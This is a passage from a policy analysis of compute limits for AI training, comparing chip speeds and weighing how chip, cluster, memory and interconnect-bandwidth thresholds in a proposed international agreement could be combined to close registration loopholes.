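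Measured training speed comes closest to what a training rule is meant to limit, but the results are hard to compare. The table uses 558 TFLOP/s per H100, the speed reported in *Deep Ignorance*. The RTX 5090 figures come from Puro-2B, which did most of its arithmetic in FP8, while the H100s used BF16. With FP8, the H100s would have been faster, and it would have taken more RTX 5090s to match them. The H20 figure comes from Yan and colleagues' comparison with the H800. By their results for text generation, only about 17 H20s would match 16 H100s, instead of 140.

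A regulator would also need a standard test program. Owners who wrote better software could exceed the measured speed, and manufacturers could optimize their chips for work other than the test. Measurements are probably more useful for revising a limit every year or two than for deciding whether a particular cluster is over it.

### Chip limits, cluster limits and how to combine them

In 2022, the United States restricted single chips only if they met both an arithmetic threshold and a link-speed threshold. This exempted gaming cards, no matter how many a buyer owned. A limit on clusters adds up the chips in each cluster, so the same exemption would have different consequences there.

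If MIRI's agreement covered only clusters that exceeded 16 H100s in both TPP and total link speed, an owner could have 112 RTX 5090s without registering them, even though they have the TPP of 47 H100s. At the per-card speed in the 96-card phase of Puro-2B, those cards would do 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year and a half, less than the two years MIRI allows for. At this size, an exemption for slow links would weaken the rule too much.

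For very large clusters, the exemption would release fewer useful groups of gaming cards, but accelerator owners could use it too. The earlier US proposal applied only to connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. DeepSeek's cluster of about 10,000 A100s had connections of 200 gigabits per second. A much larger cluster built the same way could have exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second without being covered.

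Joining the limits with "or" prevents this kind of escape but also covers weak machines with a lot of memory. It would help to set a minimum level of arithmetic, which could mean applying the memory limit only to clusters with at least four H100-equivalents. Up to 31 Sparks would then fit under the threshold instead of 10, and 26 H20s instead of 13. The limits for A100s, H200s and RTX PRO 6000s would stay at 16, nine and 13, because those clusters already exceed four H100-equivalents when they reach the memory limit.

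Regulators can also restrict links instead of using them to decide which clusters to register. Under MIRI's proposal, the agreement's technical body could limit interconnect bandwidth inside monitored facilities. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 GB/s, with 100 MB/s cables.

A 100 MB/s limit would stop conventional training across racks, but it is eight times the speed of the internet connections in Rahman's main simulations. The same proposal includes a tighter limit of 100 KB/s, enforced by devices that monitor the cables. In Rahman's slowest case, connections run at about 12 times that speed, and the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run rises from $31 million to $2.8 billion. He considers such limits unworkable for home internet connections, but inspectors could check the cables in a registered data center.
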